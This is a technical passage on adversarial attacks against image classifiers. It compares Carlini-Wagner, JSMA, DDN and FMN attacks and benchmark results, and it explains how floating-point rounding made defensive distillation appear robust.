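PGD enforces its distance limit by clipping. A minimum-distortion attack has to enforce a condition on the label instead, and no simple operation moves an image to the nearest point with a different label. Carlini and Wagner therefore turn the condition into a penalty:

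minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The function f measures a gap between logits. It is positive until the network outputs the target class and zero after that. The constant c sets the weight of this penalty relative to the distance.

Suppose an image has a single pixel value and f = max(0, 1 − 2δ), so that the label changes at δ = 0.5. With c = 0.1, the minimum lies at δ = 0.1 and the attack fails. The solution reaches the boundary only when c is at least 0.5. If f started at 0.2 instead of 1, c = 0.1 would be enough. The attacker cannot know the right value of c in advance, and Rony and colleagues found that the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across MNIST images.

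If c is very large, the first steps reduce f by the quickest route regardless of distance, and the attack tends to end at an image farther away than necessary. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST tests, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the distances grew. They use a modified binary search to find the smallest c that works, and each value they try needs a full run of the optimiser. This search is the main reason the attack takes so much more computation than a single run of PGD.

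The attack also has to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner do this by optimising a new variable w, which can take any value, and computing the pixel value from it:

x_i + δ_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1)

Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel value is always valid. Clipping the image after each step can interfere with optimisers such as Adam, whose running averages don't account for the clipping. Clipping only the copy that the network receives gives any value well past 1 a slope of zero, so the gradient cannot bring it back.

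The choice made little difference to the distortion. For random targets on MNIST, the average distortion with the preferred f was 3.47 with the tanh change of variables, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective. The change of variables adds almost no computation, and its main benefit is that the attacker can use any optimiser.

### Attacks that change few pixels

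The L0 distance only counts altered pixels, so its gradient gives no direction to follow. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack gets around this by running the L2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels:

1. Run the L2 attack, changing only pixels in the allowed set. At first this set contains every pixel.
2. Compute the gradient g of f at the resulting image, and use g_i δ_i to estimate how much the change to pixel i reduced f.
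3. Return the pixel that contributed least to its original value and remove it from the allowed set.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, then return the last successful image.

The estimate in step 2 matters because a pixel can change a lot without affecting the label much. When Carlini and Wagner instead removed the pixel with the smallest change, the final images had 1.5 times as many altered pixels.

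The L0 attack can be slow because it runs in many rounds. An Inception image has 89,401 pixels, and the untargeted attack altered 48 of them on average, so ruling out the rest one at a time could take more than 89,000 rounds. Carlini and Wagner shorten each round by starting from the previous round's solution. This makes the attack about as fast as their L2 attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it is still much slower on ImageNet.

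An earlier L0 attack by Papernot and colleagues, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), works in the opposite direction, starting with no altered pixels and adding them two at a time. For every pair of pixel values, it computes α, the sum of the target logit's slopes with respect to the two values, and β, the same sum over all the other logits. Among the pairs with positive α and negative β, JSMA picks the one with the largest −αβ and sets both values to an extreme, 0 or 255. For example, it picks a pair with α = 0.5 and β = −0.4, which scores 0.20, over a pair with α = 0.9 and β = −0.1, which scores 0.09.

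Two backward passes, one for the target logit and one for the sum of the others, give all the slopes. Most of the computation goes into comparing the pairs. Each step compares 784² = 614,656 pairs for an MNIST image, counting each order separately, and about 2³⁶, or roughly 70 billion, for an Inception image. Counting backward passes leaves out this work. Carlini and Wagner could not run JSMA on ImageNet and recorded it as failing on every image. Dropping the search over pairs made it feasible, but its success rate fell sharply.

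On smaller images, JSMA is faster than Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack but changes more pixels. For random targets, the version of JSMA that uses logits changed an average of 56 pixels on MNIST and 58 on CIFAR-10, compared with 16 and 13 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Their attack took two to ten times as long as JSMA, but they had first made JSMA 50 times faster.

### Why minimising the L-infinity distance directly fails

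Carlini and Wagner tried to find the smallest L-infinity change by minimising the penalty formula c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞, but got very poor results because the L-infinity distance depends only on the largest change. Suppose two pixel values have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The distance term pushes the first change down but has no effect on the second, which f may still be pushing up. After one step the changes might be 0.49 and 0.50, and after the next 0.50 and 0.49 again. The optimiser can go on like this without reducing the distance.

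Their solution is to penalise every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σ_i max(0, |δ_i| − τ)

If τ is 0.45, the penalty pushes both values down at once. The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the optimiser finds a solution with every change below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. It stops when it can no longer get all the changes below τ. To choose c, the attack starts with a very small value and doubles it until it succeeds.

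If each round lowers the threshold τ by 10%, it takes about 17 rounds to get from 1 to 0.16, the average distance for random targets on MNIST, and about 41 to get to 0.013, the average on CIFAR-10. A sign attack doesn't need these rounds because it fixes the limit in advance and clips each pixel's change to it.

### How close each L-infinity attack gets

Carlini and Wagner compared their L-infinity attack with targeted versions of FGSM and the iterative sign method on undefended networks. For the sign attacks, they tried a range of budgets and kept the smallest one that worked, with α fixed at 1/256 for the iterative method. Each cell gives the average distance for successful attacks, on the 0 to 1 scale, and the success rate.

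| Dataset and target | FGSM | Iterative sign | Carlini-Wagner L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 0.22 (100%) | 0.14 (100%) | 0.13 (100%) |
| MNIST, random | 0.26 (42%) | 0.19 (100%) | 0.16 (100%) |
| MNIST, hardest | none (0%) | 0.26 (100%) | 0.23 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 0.015 (99%) | 0.0078 (100%) | 0.0092 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10, random | 0.029 (51%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) |
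| CIFAR-10, hardest | 0.34 (1%) | 0.023 (100%) | 0.019 (100%) |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.004 (100%) | 0.004 (100%) | 0.004 (100%) |
| ImageNet, random | 0.064 (2%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.006 (100%) |
| ImageNet, hardest | none (0%) | 0.03 (98%) | 0.01 (100%) |

FGSM is adequate only when the attacker will accept almost any wrong class. With a random ImageNet target, it failed on 98% of images at every budget, because a single step in a fixed direction often misses the target's region. Its averages also make it look better than it is, because they exclude the images on which it failed.

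The iterative sign method came much closer. It always succeeded on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and its distances for random and hardest targets were 8% to 21% larger than the Carlini-Wagner attack's. For the easiest CIFAR-10 targets it found smaller changes, 0.0078 against 0.0092, or about 2.0 grey levels against 2.3. This is an exception to the claim in Carlini and Wagner's summary that their attacks are never worse than earlier ones. Their search lowers the threshold by 10% at a time and ends at the first failure, which may explain why it sometimes stops a fraction of a grey level too soon. The Carlini-Wagner attack's extra computation made a large difference only on ImageNet, where the distance for the hardest targets fell from 0.03 to 0.01.

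Carlini and Wagner estimate that their attacks are about ten times slower than the iterative sign method, and 10 to 100 times slower than the other earlier L2 and L-infinity attacks. The sign method in this comparison includes a search over budgets, so a single run at one budget would be faster still. They did not publish exact timings because they had optimised the programs to different degrees and thought the comparison would have been unfair. Their L2 attack and FGSM processed many images in parallel, which made the L2 attack 10 to 100 times faster, while their L0 and L-infinity attacks and JSMA did not. They add that no attack took more than a few minutes per image, which is fast enough for a real adversary.

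### Is the norm what makes sign attacks cheap?

An attack makes the same passes through the network under an L-infinity budget as under an L2 budget, so these comparisons don't show that the L-infinity budget itself reduces computation. Only the arithmetic on the pixel values differs, with a sign and a clip for L-infinity and a division by the length for L2.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, timed the L2 and L-infinity versions of PGD on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. With the same software library, 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes took 260.3 seconds for L2 and 260.9 seconds for L-infinity.

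Some of their timings are less consistent. PGD from the Foolbox library took 434 seconds in L2 and 727 in L-infinity on that network, but 729 in L2 and 450 in L-infinity on a defended one. The norm probably doesn't explain these differences, since the order reverses. The team ran the tests on a shared computing cluster, and the libraries also batch images differently.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) gives a cleaner comparison because it tests one algorithm under four norms. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the algorithm took 24.8 milliseconds per query in L-infinity, 24.9 in L2, 26.3 in L0 and 27.3 in L1. The choice of norm therefore changes the time per query by about 10% at most.

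The attack needs less computation mostly because its budget is fixed. Rony and colleagues point out that finding the worst image in a fixed region is easier than finding the nearest misclassified one. With a fixed budget, the limits on perturbation size and pixel range both apply directly to the pixel values, so clipping or rescaling can enforce them. Minimizing the distortion involves a limit on the network's output, which requires a penalty and a search for its weight.

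A sign attack loses much of its advantage when it must also find the smallest budget at which it succeeds. Cinà and colleagues run every fixed-budget attack ten times to search for that budget. For L-infinity, the search starts at one grey level and doubles the budget after each failure. If the attack fails at 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds at 8, the remaining six runs repeatedly halve the interval between 4 and 8 until it is 0.06 grey levels wide. With 100 steps per run, the search takes 1,000 passes, compared with 100 for a single run.

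The search is worth the computation if the evaluator wants robust accuracy at many budgets, but not for a test at one stated budget.

### Adjusting the budget during the attack

Later minimum-distortion attacks avoid the repeated runs by changing the budget at every step. Rony and colleagues' L2 attack, DDN (decoupled direction and norm), first takes a step of fixed length along the gradient. It then reduces the permitted distance by 5% if the current image already fools the network, or increases it by 5% if not, and rescales the whole perturbation to that distance. DDN needs no penalty constant. When the image crosses back and forth over the boundary, one increase and one decrease multiply the distance by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so it keeps shrinking slowly.

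The table compares 100 steps of DDN with the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack at up to nine runs of 10,000 steps. The times are for 1,000 images, and the distances are averages for untargeted attacks.

| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner passes | Carlini-Wagner distance | Carlini-Wagner time | DDN distance | DDN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54,007 | 1.396 | 14 minutes | 1.456 | 1.5 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 36,009 | 0.154 | 30 minutes | 0.150 | 4.7 seconds |
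| ImageNet | 21,309 | 0.469 | 35.5 hours | 0.383 | 9.9 minutes |

DDN found slightly larger changes than the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST and smaller ones on the other two datasets. It failed on 0.4% of the ImageNet images with 100 steps and on none with 300. When Rony and colleagues limited the Carlini-Wagner attack to 100 steps and tuned its settings for each dataset, its average distance on ImageNet rose to 0.986, so at least some of its extra steps had been useful.

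DDN works only for L2. Pintor and colleagues extended the idea to L0, L1 and L-infinity with the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN). Until FMN finds a misclassified image, it sets the budget with a linear estimate:

ε = ‖δ‖ + (logit gap) / ‖g‖_q

Here g is the gradient of the gap between the true-class logit and the highest other logit. For an L-infinity attack, ‖g‖_q is the sum of the absolute slopes, which is also how much a sign step closes the gap per unit of budget. In the earlier four-pixel example, this sum is 1.22, so a gap of 0.122 at the original image gives a first budget of 0.1. After its first success, FMN raises or lowers the budget by a percentage that shrinks over the run. *HO-FMN* (2024), a study of how to tune the attack's settings, describes a version that starts with no limit on the budget.

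In L-infinity, FMN needed between 5 and 34 queries on average to come within 10% of the result it reached after 1,000. The total work was greater than these figures suggest, because Pintor and colleagues ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image with different settings or starting points and kept the best result. When each attack used one setting for a whole dataset, the median L-infinity distance on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 0.034 for FMN, compared with 0.038 for FAB and 0.044 for the Brendel-Bethge attack, two methods that follow the decision boundary.

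The fast adaptive boundary (FAB) attack approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface and moves towards the nearest point on it. This requires gradients for all the output classes, which makes the attack slow when there are many classes. On the same CIFAR-10 network, FAB took 84.6 milliseconds per query. The Brendel-Bethge attack, which solves a small optimisation problem at every step, took 61.3 milliseconds.

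Pintor and colleagues also compared FMN with PGD at fixed budgets on two ImageNet networks. With an L-infinity budget of 0.0004, FMN fooled one network on 55.2% of images and PGD on 51.0%, while both attacks fooled the other network on 49.0%. This budget is a tenth of a grey level, so rounding pixels to whole grey levels would undo every change. The test compares how well the algorithms optimise, but it has little bearing on attacks with stored images.

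### A benchmark with equal numbers of passes

Each new attack tends to look best in the paper that introduces it, partly because researchers give competing attacks different amounts of computation. Cinà and colleagues instead cap every attack at 2,000 passes per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. According to the project's website, AttackBench covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, tested on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models.

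The benchmark scores attacks over a range of budgets. For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest change that any attack found, and use these distances to plot a best-known curve of robust accuracy against epsilon. The score, called optimality, compares the area under an attack's own curve with the area under the best-known one:

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the best-known curve reaches zero, and A and A* are the areas under the attack's curve and the best-known curve. If ρ is 0.9, ε₀ is 10 grey levels, A* is 3 and A is 3.6, the score is 5.4/6, or 90%. The table gives averages over five CIFAR-10 models. Scores under different distances are not comparable, because each distance has its own best-known curve.

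| Distance | Attack | Optimality | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | Auto-PGD with search | 97.5% | 775 | 755 |
| L-infinity | BIM with search | 94.6% | 999 | 989 |
| L-infinity | FGSM with search | 62.9% | 40 | 20 |
| L2 | DDN | 92.9% | 998 | 998 |
| L2 | Auto-PGD with search | 92.9% | 775 | 755 |
| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | 999 | 999 |
| L0 | FMN | 85.3% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
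| L0 | VFGA | 80.2% | 388 | 18 |

Under the L-infinity norm, sign attacks with a search did better than attacks designed to find the smallest change. A version of Auto-PGD that targets several classes in turn ranked first on both CIFAR-10 (97.6%) and ImageNet (99.2%). On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, FAB scored about the same as PGD, 97.7% against 96.9%. But on a network whose defence obscures the gradients, FAB scored 0.6% and PGD 81.9%, so FAB would be a poor choice as the only attack.

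The cap also tests Carlini and Wagner's remark that most of their steps are unnecessary. On the undefended network, one implementation of their L2 attack scored 96.0% with 999 forward and 999 backward passes, close to the best L2 attacks. The L-infinity version in the same library scored only 61.0%. Shrinking the threshold evidently does not work well with so few passes, at least in that implementation.

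Sparse attacks now take much less computation than JSMA did. The highest-scoring L0 attack, σ-zero, reached 99.8% on ImageNet within the cap. An L0 version of PGD scored 39.2% and took 1,680 seconds, compared with 345 seconds for σ-zero, although the PGD version made slightly fewer passes. VFGA, a sparse attack that stops at its first success, was the fastest, but it fooled the ImageNet models on only 63.6% of images even with no limit on the change.

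Differences between implementations can outweigh differences between attacks. Under the L1 norm, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the ART library's version scored about 26%. ART defaults to five random starts instead of one, which used up the passes before the search could reach smaller budgets. Anyone comparing attacks should therefore check the default number of restarts as well as the number of steps.

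### Attacks inside the training loop

A slow attack is usually only an inconvenience when testing a finished model, but adversarial training runs the attack on every batch before updating the weights. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven PGD steps, so each update took seven passes for the attack and one for the weights, about eight times the computation of ordinary training. Their MNIST training used 40 steps, or 41 passes per update, while training with FGSM needs only two.

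The full Carlini-Wagner attack is too slow for adversarial training. At the speeds Rony and colleagues measured on their small test network, attacking the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images once would take about 25 hours, compared with about four minutes for 100 steps of DDN. They used DDN to train a larger CIFAR-10 network, which kept 67.6% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, while the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 56.1%. This comparison favours DDN because Mądry and colleagues trained their network against L-infinity attacks.

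Training against FGSM takes the least compute but can fail badly. Mądry and colleagues found that with large budgets, networks trained this way resisted only the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. With smaller budgets, FGSM was often a reasonable substitute for PGD.

In the sudden form of this failure, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD collapses partway through training while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high or rises. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's FGSM-trained network, described earlier, is an example. One-step training should therefore include short PGD tests at regular intervals, since the training loss will not show the collapse.

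*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reviews the many attempts to keep FGSM training fast without the collapse in robustness. One method starts FGSM from a random point, and another adds stronger noise and doesn't clip the perturbation to epsilon. Others vary the step size, or store each image's perturbation and start from it in the next pass through the data. Still others add a penalty to the training loss, for example to keep the gradients at nearby points aligned.

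You and Lee leave the attack as it is and change the loss that the weights minimise. If z is the vector of logits for the clean image and z′ the vector for the attacked one, the cross-entropy loss J satisfies

J(z′) ≤ J(z) + (z′ − z) · ∇J(z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖₂²

They train on the right-hand side, which penalises any large movement of the logits, including movement that has not yet raised the loss much. In the earlier example, an attack changed the logits for cat, dog and ship from (4, 2, 1) to (2.5, 3, 1). The three terms are 0.17, 0.35 and 0.81, so the bound is 1.33, and the actual loss is 1.05. The gradient with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label, so computing the bound requires no further attack steps. You and Lee report that training on the bound made existing one-step methods considerably more robust without much increase in training time.

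## Why cross-entropy stalls on a defensively distilled network

Unlike adversarial training, defensive distillation uses only clean images. It trains two networks, one after the other, and in its designers' tests it stopped almost every attack, including FGSM. Misclassified images still existed close to the originals, but the attacks missed them, largely because the computer had rounded the gradients to zero.

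### Two networks and a temperature

Hinton and colleagues introduced distillation as a way to compress a large network into a smaller one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, gave both networks the same architecture and used the method to make the second one harder to attack. The method relies on a softmax with a temperature T, which divides the logits before converting them into probabilities:

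p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities without changing their order. In the earlier cat, dog and ship example, raising T from 1 to 10 changes the probabilities from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 100.
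2. Run this network on every training image at the same temperature and record its probabilities. These are the soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same architecture on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature of the second network to 1 and use it to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues expected the soft labels to help because they contain more information than ordinary ones. With an ordinary label, training pushes the network towards complete confidence that a badly written 7 is a 7. A soft label might assign 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "1", since the digit resembles both. A network trained on such labels should fit the training images less tightly, and its output should change more gradually around them. But the training loss is lowest when the second network exactly reproduces the first one's outputs, so perfect training would bring no benefit.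 Papernot and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on real training being imperfect.

They also expected the temperature to make the network less sensitive to its input. The slope of probability p_i with respect to one pixel value x_k is

∂p_i/∂x_k = (1/T) · p_i · Σ_l p_l (∂z_i/∂x_k − ∂z_l/∂x_k)

For fixed logits, a higher temperature can increase the slope of a confident network. With two classes and a logit gap of 10, the factor that multiplies the slope of the gap is p(1 − p)/T. It rises from 0.00005 at T = 1 to 0.02 at T = 5, which makes the slope several hundred times larger. "Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" wrongly concludes from the 1/T factor and the division inside the exponentials that a higher temperature always reduces the slope when the logits are fixed.

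The deployed network also runs at T = 1, where the 1/T factor has no effect. Papernot and colleagues assumed that the lower sensitivity from training at a high temperature would persist in the weights, and wrote that this needed further formal analysis.

### The original results

They tested the defence with JSMA, the L0 attack that changes two pixel values at a time. For each dataset they took 100 test images and tried to get the network to classify each one as each of the nine wrong classes, changing at most 112 pixel values per attempt. The table gives the share of these 900 attempts that succeeded.

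| Distillation temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The MNIST figure at T = 100 corresponds to four successes in 900 attempts. The defence lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 1.37 percentage points on either dataset.

*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) then tested FGSM on all 10,000 MNIST test images with an epsilon of 0.3. The attack succeeded on 88.03% of them without distillation and on fewer than 1.5% with distillation at T = 100. Distilled MNIST networks misclassify roughly 1% of clean digits, so if the success count includes those errors, FGSM added almost none.

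Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients that an attacker would use. At T = 100, the average size of the gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. They took this as evidence that distillation had made the network smoother.

### Why the logits grow

During training at temperature T, the loss depends on the logits z only through z/T. To fit the labels, z/T has to be about as large as the logits of an ordinary network, so z grows to about T times that size. When the user sets the temperature to 1, the softmax receives these enlarged logits undivided.

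Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, gave this explanation and checked it on MNIST. The mean L1 norm of the logits was 5.8 for an undistilled network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100, an 83-fold increase. The norm varied a lot between images, with standard deviations of 6.4 and 457, so a distilled network can still have modest logits on some images.

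Changing the temperature from T to 1 raises the ratio of any two probabilities to the power T. If the network gives "7" a probability of 0.6 and "1" a probability of 0.4 at T = 100, the ratio is 1.5. At T = 1 the ratio is 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷, so the network gives "7" practically all of the probability.

The original paper contains evidence of the same effect. Papernot and colleagues measured average confidence on CIFAR-10, counting each misclassified image as zero, and found that it rose from 71.85% at T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20. The T = 20 network's accuracy was 81.39%, so its average confidence on the images it classified correctly was about 99.6%.

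Dividing all the logits by the same positive number does not change which one is largest. A distilled network therefore assigns each image the same label at T = 1 as at T = 100, and the same altered images fool it. Setting the temperature back to 1 cannot make the network more robust, but it can greatly change the gradient an attacker computes.

### The direction of the cross-entropy gradient

Differentiating the cross-entropy loss, log Σ_j exp(z_j) − z_y, with respect to the image gives

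∇J = Σ_j p_j ∇z_j − ∇z_y

Because the probabilities add up to 1, ∇z_y equals Σ_j p_j ∇z_y. Substituting this and combining the sums cancels the term for the true class and leaves

∇J = Σ_{i≠y} p_i (∇z_i − ∇z_y)

Each difference ∇z_i − ∇z_y points in the direction that most quickly raises the logit of wrong class i relative to that of the true class y. The cross-entropy gradient is the sum of these differences, each weighted by the probability of its wrong class. The weights sum to 1 − p_y, so the gradient usually shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the right answer.

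Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, use this form to study what happens when every logit is multiplied by a constant c. The gradient becomes

∇J = c Σ_{i≠y} p_i (∇z_i − ∇z_y)

where the probabilities now come from the enlarged logits. Let j be the wrong class with the largest logit. The weight of any other wrong class i, relative to the weight of j, is exp(−c(z_j − z_i)), which approaches zero as c grows. Unless two wrong classes are tied, only one term matters in the end:

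∇J ≈ c · p_j · (∇z_j − ∇z_y)

The margin loss, z_j − z_y, has the gradient ∇z_j − ∇z_y. For large logits, the cross-entropy gradient therefore differs from the margin gradient mainly in length, which the sign step ignores. With exact arithmetic, an attacker could follow the sign of a gradient as small as 10⁻⁸⁷, and distillation would not stop the attack.

### Where 32-bit numbers run out

Neural networks usually run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits and a limited range of exponents. To avoid overflow, software normally subtracts the largest logit before taking exponentials. For a correctly classified image, the true class then contributes exp(0) = 1 to the softmax sum, and each wrong class contributes exp(−gap), where the gap is the true-class logit minus the wrong-class logit.

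At a gap of about 17, exp(−gap) is so small that adding it to 1 gives exactly 1. The computed probability of the true class is then 1 and the loss is 0. The gradient is still nonzero, but it is wrong. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) explain in *Busting the Paper Ballot* that backpropagation starts from the probabilities minus the one-hot label (1 for the true class, 0 for the others). The weight on ∇z_y is therefore p_y − 1, which is now zero, while the weights on the wrong classes are small but nonzero. The attack still pushes the wrong logits up but no longer pushes the true one down.

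Losing the true-class term can reverse the gradient's sign at a pixel. Suppose that raising a pixel value by one unit raises the true-class logit by 3 and the highest wrong logit by 1. The attacker should lower the pixel value, because raising it widens the gap between the two logits by 2. Without the true-class term, the computed slope is positive, so the sign step raises the pixel value instead.

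At a gap of about 104, the probability of the wrong class also rounds to zero. The smallest positive 32-bit number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and anything less than half of that becomes 0. Positive numbers below about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ are subnormal and have fewer significant digits. Some hardware and software settings replace them with zero, which lowers the limit to a gap of about 87. Backpropagation also multiplies these tiny probabilities by the slopes of the logits, so a pixel's gradient can reach zero at a smaller gap if its slopes are small.

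Once every weight is zero, the whole gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the sign step leaves every pixel unchanged. BIM then computes the same zero gradient at every remaining step. PGD with a random start stays at its starting point, so each restart only tests one randomly perturbed image. A larger step size does not help because it multiplies zero, and rescaling the gradient afterwards cannot recover the lost signs.

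For a network distilled at T = 100, a logit gap of 104 at T = 1 is only 1.04 at the training temperature, where the true class is just 2.8 times as probable as the runner-up. The gradient can therefore vanish even on images the network was quite unsure about during training.

The limits depend on the number format. This table gives the approximate logit gaps, assuming that the software keeps subnormal numbers.

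| Format | True class rounds to 1 | Wrong class rounds to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 8 | 17 |
| 32-bit | 17 | 104 |
| 64-bit | 37 | 745 |

Switching to 64-bit numbers restores a nonzero gradient for logit gaps between 104 and 745, but the true-class term is still missing. An attack that starts moving after the switch may therefore still step in a poor direction.

### Four logits, three scales

For example, an image might have the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), where the first class is the true one. Subtracting the largest logit from each and exponentiating gives 1, 0.135, 0.018 and 0.007, which add up to 1.160. The probabilities are 0.862, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.006, and the loss is log 1.160 = 0.149. The table gives the weights on the four logits' gradients, in order, for these logits and for the same logits multiplied by 10 and by 100.

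| Logits | Exact loss | Exact weights | Weights in 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1, 0) | 0.149 | −0.138, 0.117, 0.016, 0.006 | the same |
| (50, 30, 10, 0) | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | −2.1 × 10⁻⁹, 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸, 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 0, 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸, 1.9 × 10⁻²² |
| (500, 300, 100, 0) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | −1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷, 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷, 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴, 7.1 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

With the original logits, the runner-up has 84% of the weight on the wrong classes. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives it almost all of that weight, so the exact gradient points in the same direction as the margin gradient, but in 32-bit arithmetic the true-class term rounds to zero. Multiplying by 100 makes the entire computed gradient zero. The network gives the same label in all three cases.

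### How much of the original result does rounding explain?

Papernot and colleagues used 32-bit numbers, so the average gradients below 10⁻⁴⁰ that they measured for 7,908 CIFAR-10 images were at or near the limit of what the computer could represent. Gradients this small show that the softmax had saturated, meaning that its output was almost exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, but not that the logits or the labels had become less sensitive to changes in the image.

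Rounding also explains why JSMA failed in the original tests of defensive distillation. The defense's designers told Carlini and Wagner that the tests used JSMA gradients computed from the softmax probabilities, and these gradients also round to zero. L-BFGS and DeepFool, two L2 attacks, fail for the same reason.

Gradients that round entirely to zero cannot explain the whole decline, though, because JSMA's success on MNIST had already fallen to 24.67% at T = 5. The gap between two logits cannot exceed the L1 norm of the logits, which averaged 5.8 on Carlini and Wagner's undistilled copy of the network. If distillation at T = 5 makes the logits five times larger, a typical gap would be at most about 29. That is too small for the whole gradient to vanish but large enough for the true-class term to round to zero. This partial rounding may explain the early drop, but none of these papers tested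 that.

JSMA can also fail when gradients do not vanish. When it uses the logits directly, it treats changes in all logits as equally important, even for a class that has no realistic chance of being predicted. It can then reject a pair of pixels that would help the target class because the pair also raises the logit of a very unlikely class. Carlini and Wagner argue that distillation magnifies this flaw by making all the logits larger.

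FGSM's failure is harder to explain. Carlini and Wagner report that dividing the logits by T before the softmax stops the gradients from vanishing, yet distillation still resisted FGSM after this change, and they say they cannot explain why. Rounding is therefore enough to stall the unmodified attack, but removing it does not guarantee that a single step will succeed. FGSM's failure was not evidence of robustness, because Carlini and Wagner's own attacks, which use a loss based on the logits, succeeded on every image they tried.

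### The same failure without distillation

Any network with large enough logits can have this problem. Croce and Hein demonstrated it on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had trained with a different defence. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and for each divisor attacked 1,000 test images with 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a budget of 0.031. They recorded the share of gradient entries that were exactly zero and the accuracy after the attack.

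With the original logits, almost every entry of the loss gradient was zero and PGD had little effect. Dividing the logits reduced the share of zeros, and the measured robust accuracy fell sharply. The division doesn't change the predicted labels, so the network's robustness stayed the same and the high accuracy at the original scale was a measurement error.

In Croce and Hein's larger comparison, the network's clean accuracy on the full test set was 81.30%, and six versions of PGD and Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss each left it at 78.94%. The margin loss brought accuracy down to about 40%, so an evaluator who took the close agreement among the cross-entropy attacks as a sign that they had converged would have overestimated the network's robustness. Yu and colleagues found nearly the same difference when they retested the network, with 79.12% under cross-entropy and 40.07% under the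 margin loss.

Mahmood and colleagues found zero gradients in undefended networks. They trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot, an easy task on which the networks became extremely confident. They ran PGD on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles and checked whether the largest gradient entry was exactly zero. For a ResNet-20 trained on clearly marked and blank bubbles, that entry was zero at the first step on all 1,000 images.

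A smaller convolutional network had zero gradients on all 500 marked bubbles but on none of the blank ones. For the blank bubbles, the average probability of the wrong class was about 10⁻²¹, which is small enough for the true-class probability to round to 1 but far too large to round to 0 itself. A linear support vector machine, which was less confident on these images, never produced a zero gradient.

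*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports that training at high temperatures brings "enormous robustness" against untargeted gradient-based attacks. High-temperature training also enlarges the logits, which can reduce the cross-entropy gradient to zero, so an evaluator should count the zero gradients before concluding that the network is robust.

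## Choosing a loss that still gives a gradient

Changing the loss can be enough to make the attack work again on a distilled network. The smallest change is to divide the logits by the distillation temperature T before the softmax. At T = 100, the earlier example logits (500, 300, 100, 0) become (5, 3, 1, 0), and 32-bit numbers can represent the cross-entropy gradient. The division doesn't change the predicted labels, so any image that fools the network with divided logits also fools the original.

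### Dividing by the temperature

Carlini and Wagner published this repair in July 2016 as one of three changes to JSMA, the L0 attack that sets pairs of pixels to an extreme value. They took the slopes from the divided softmax, ranked pixels by α − β instead of −αβ, and searched single pixels instead of pairs. The division probably accounts for most of the improvement. Probabilities add up to 1, so if the target's probability rises by α, the others' total falls by α, and β = −α. In exact arithmetic, both rules then prefer the pixels with the largest α, and the best pair is the two best single pixels.

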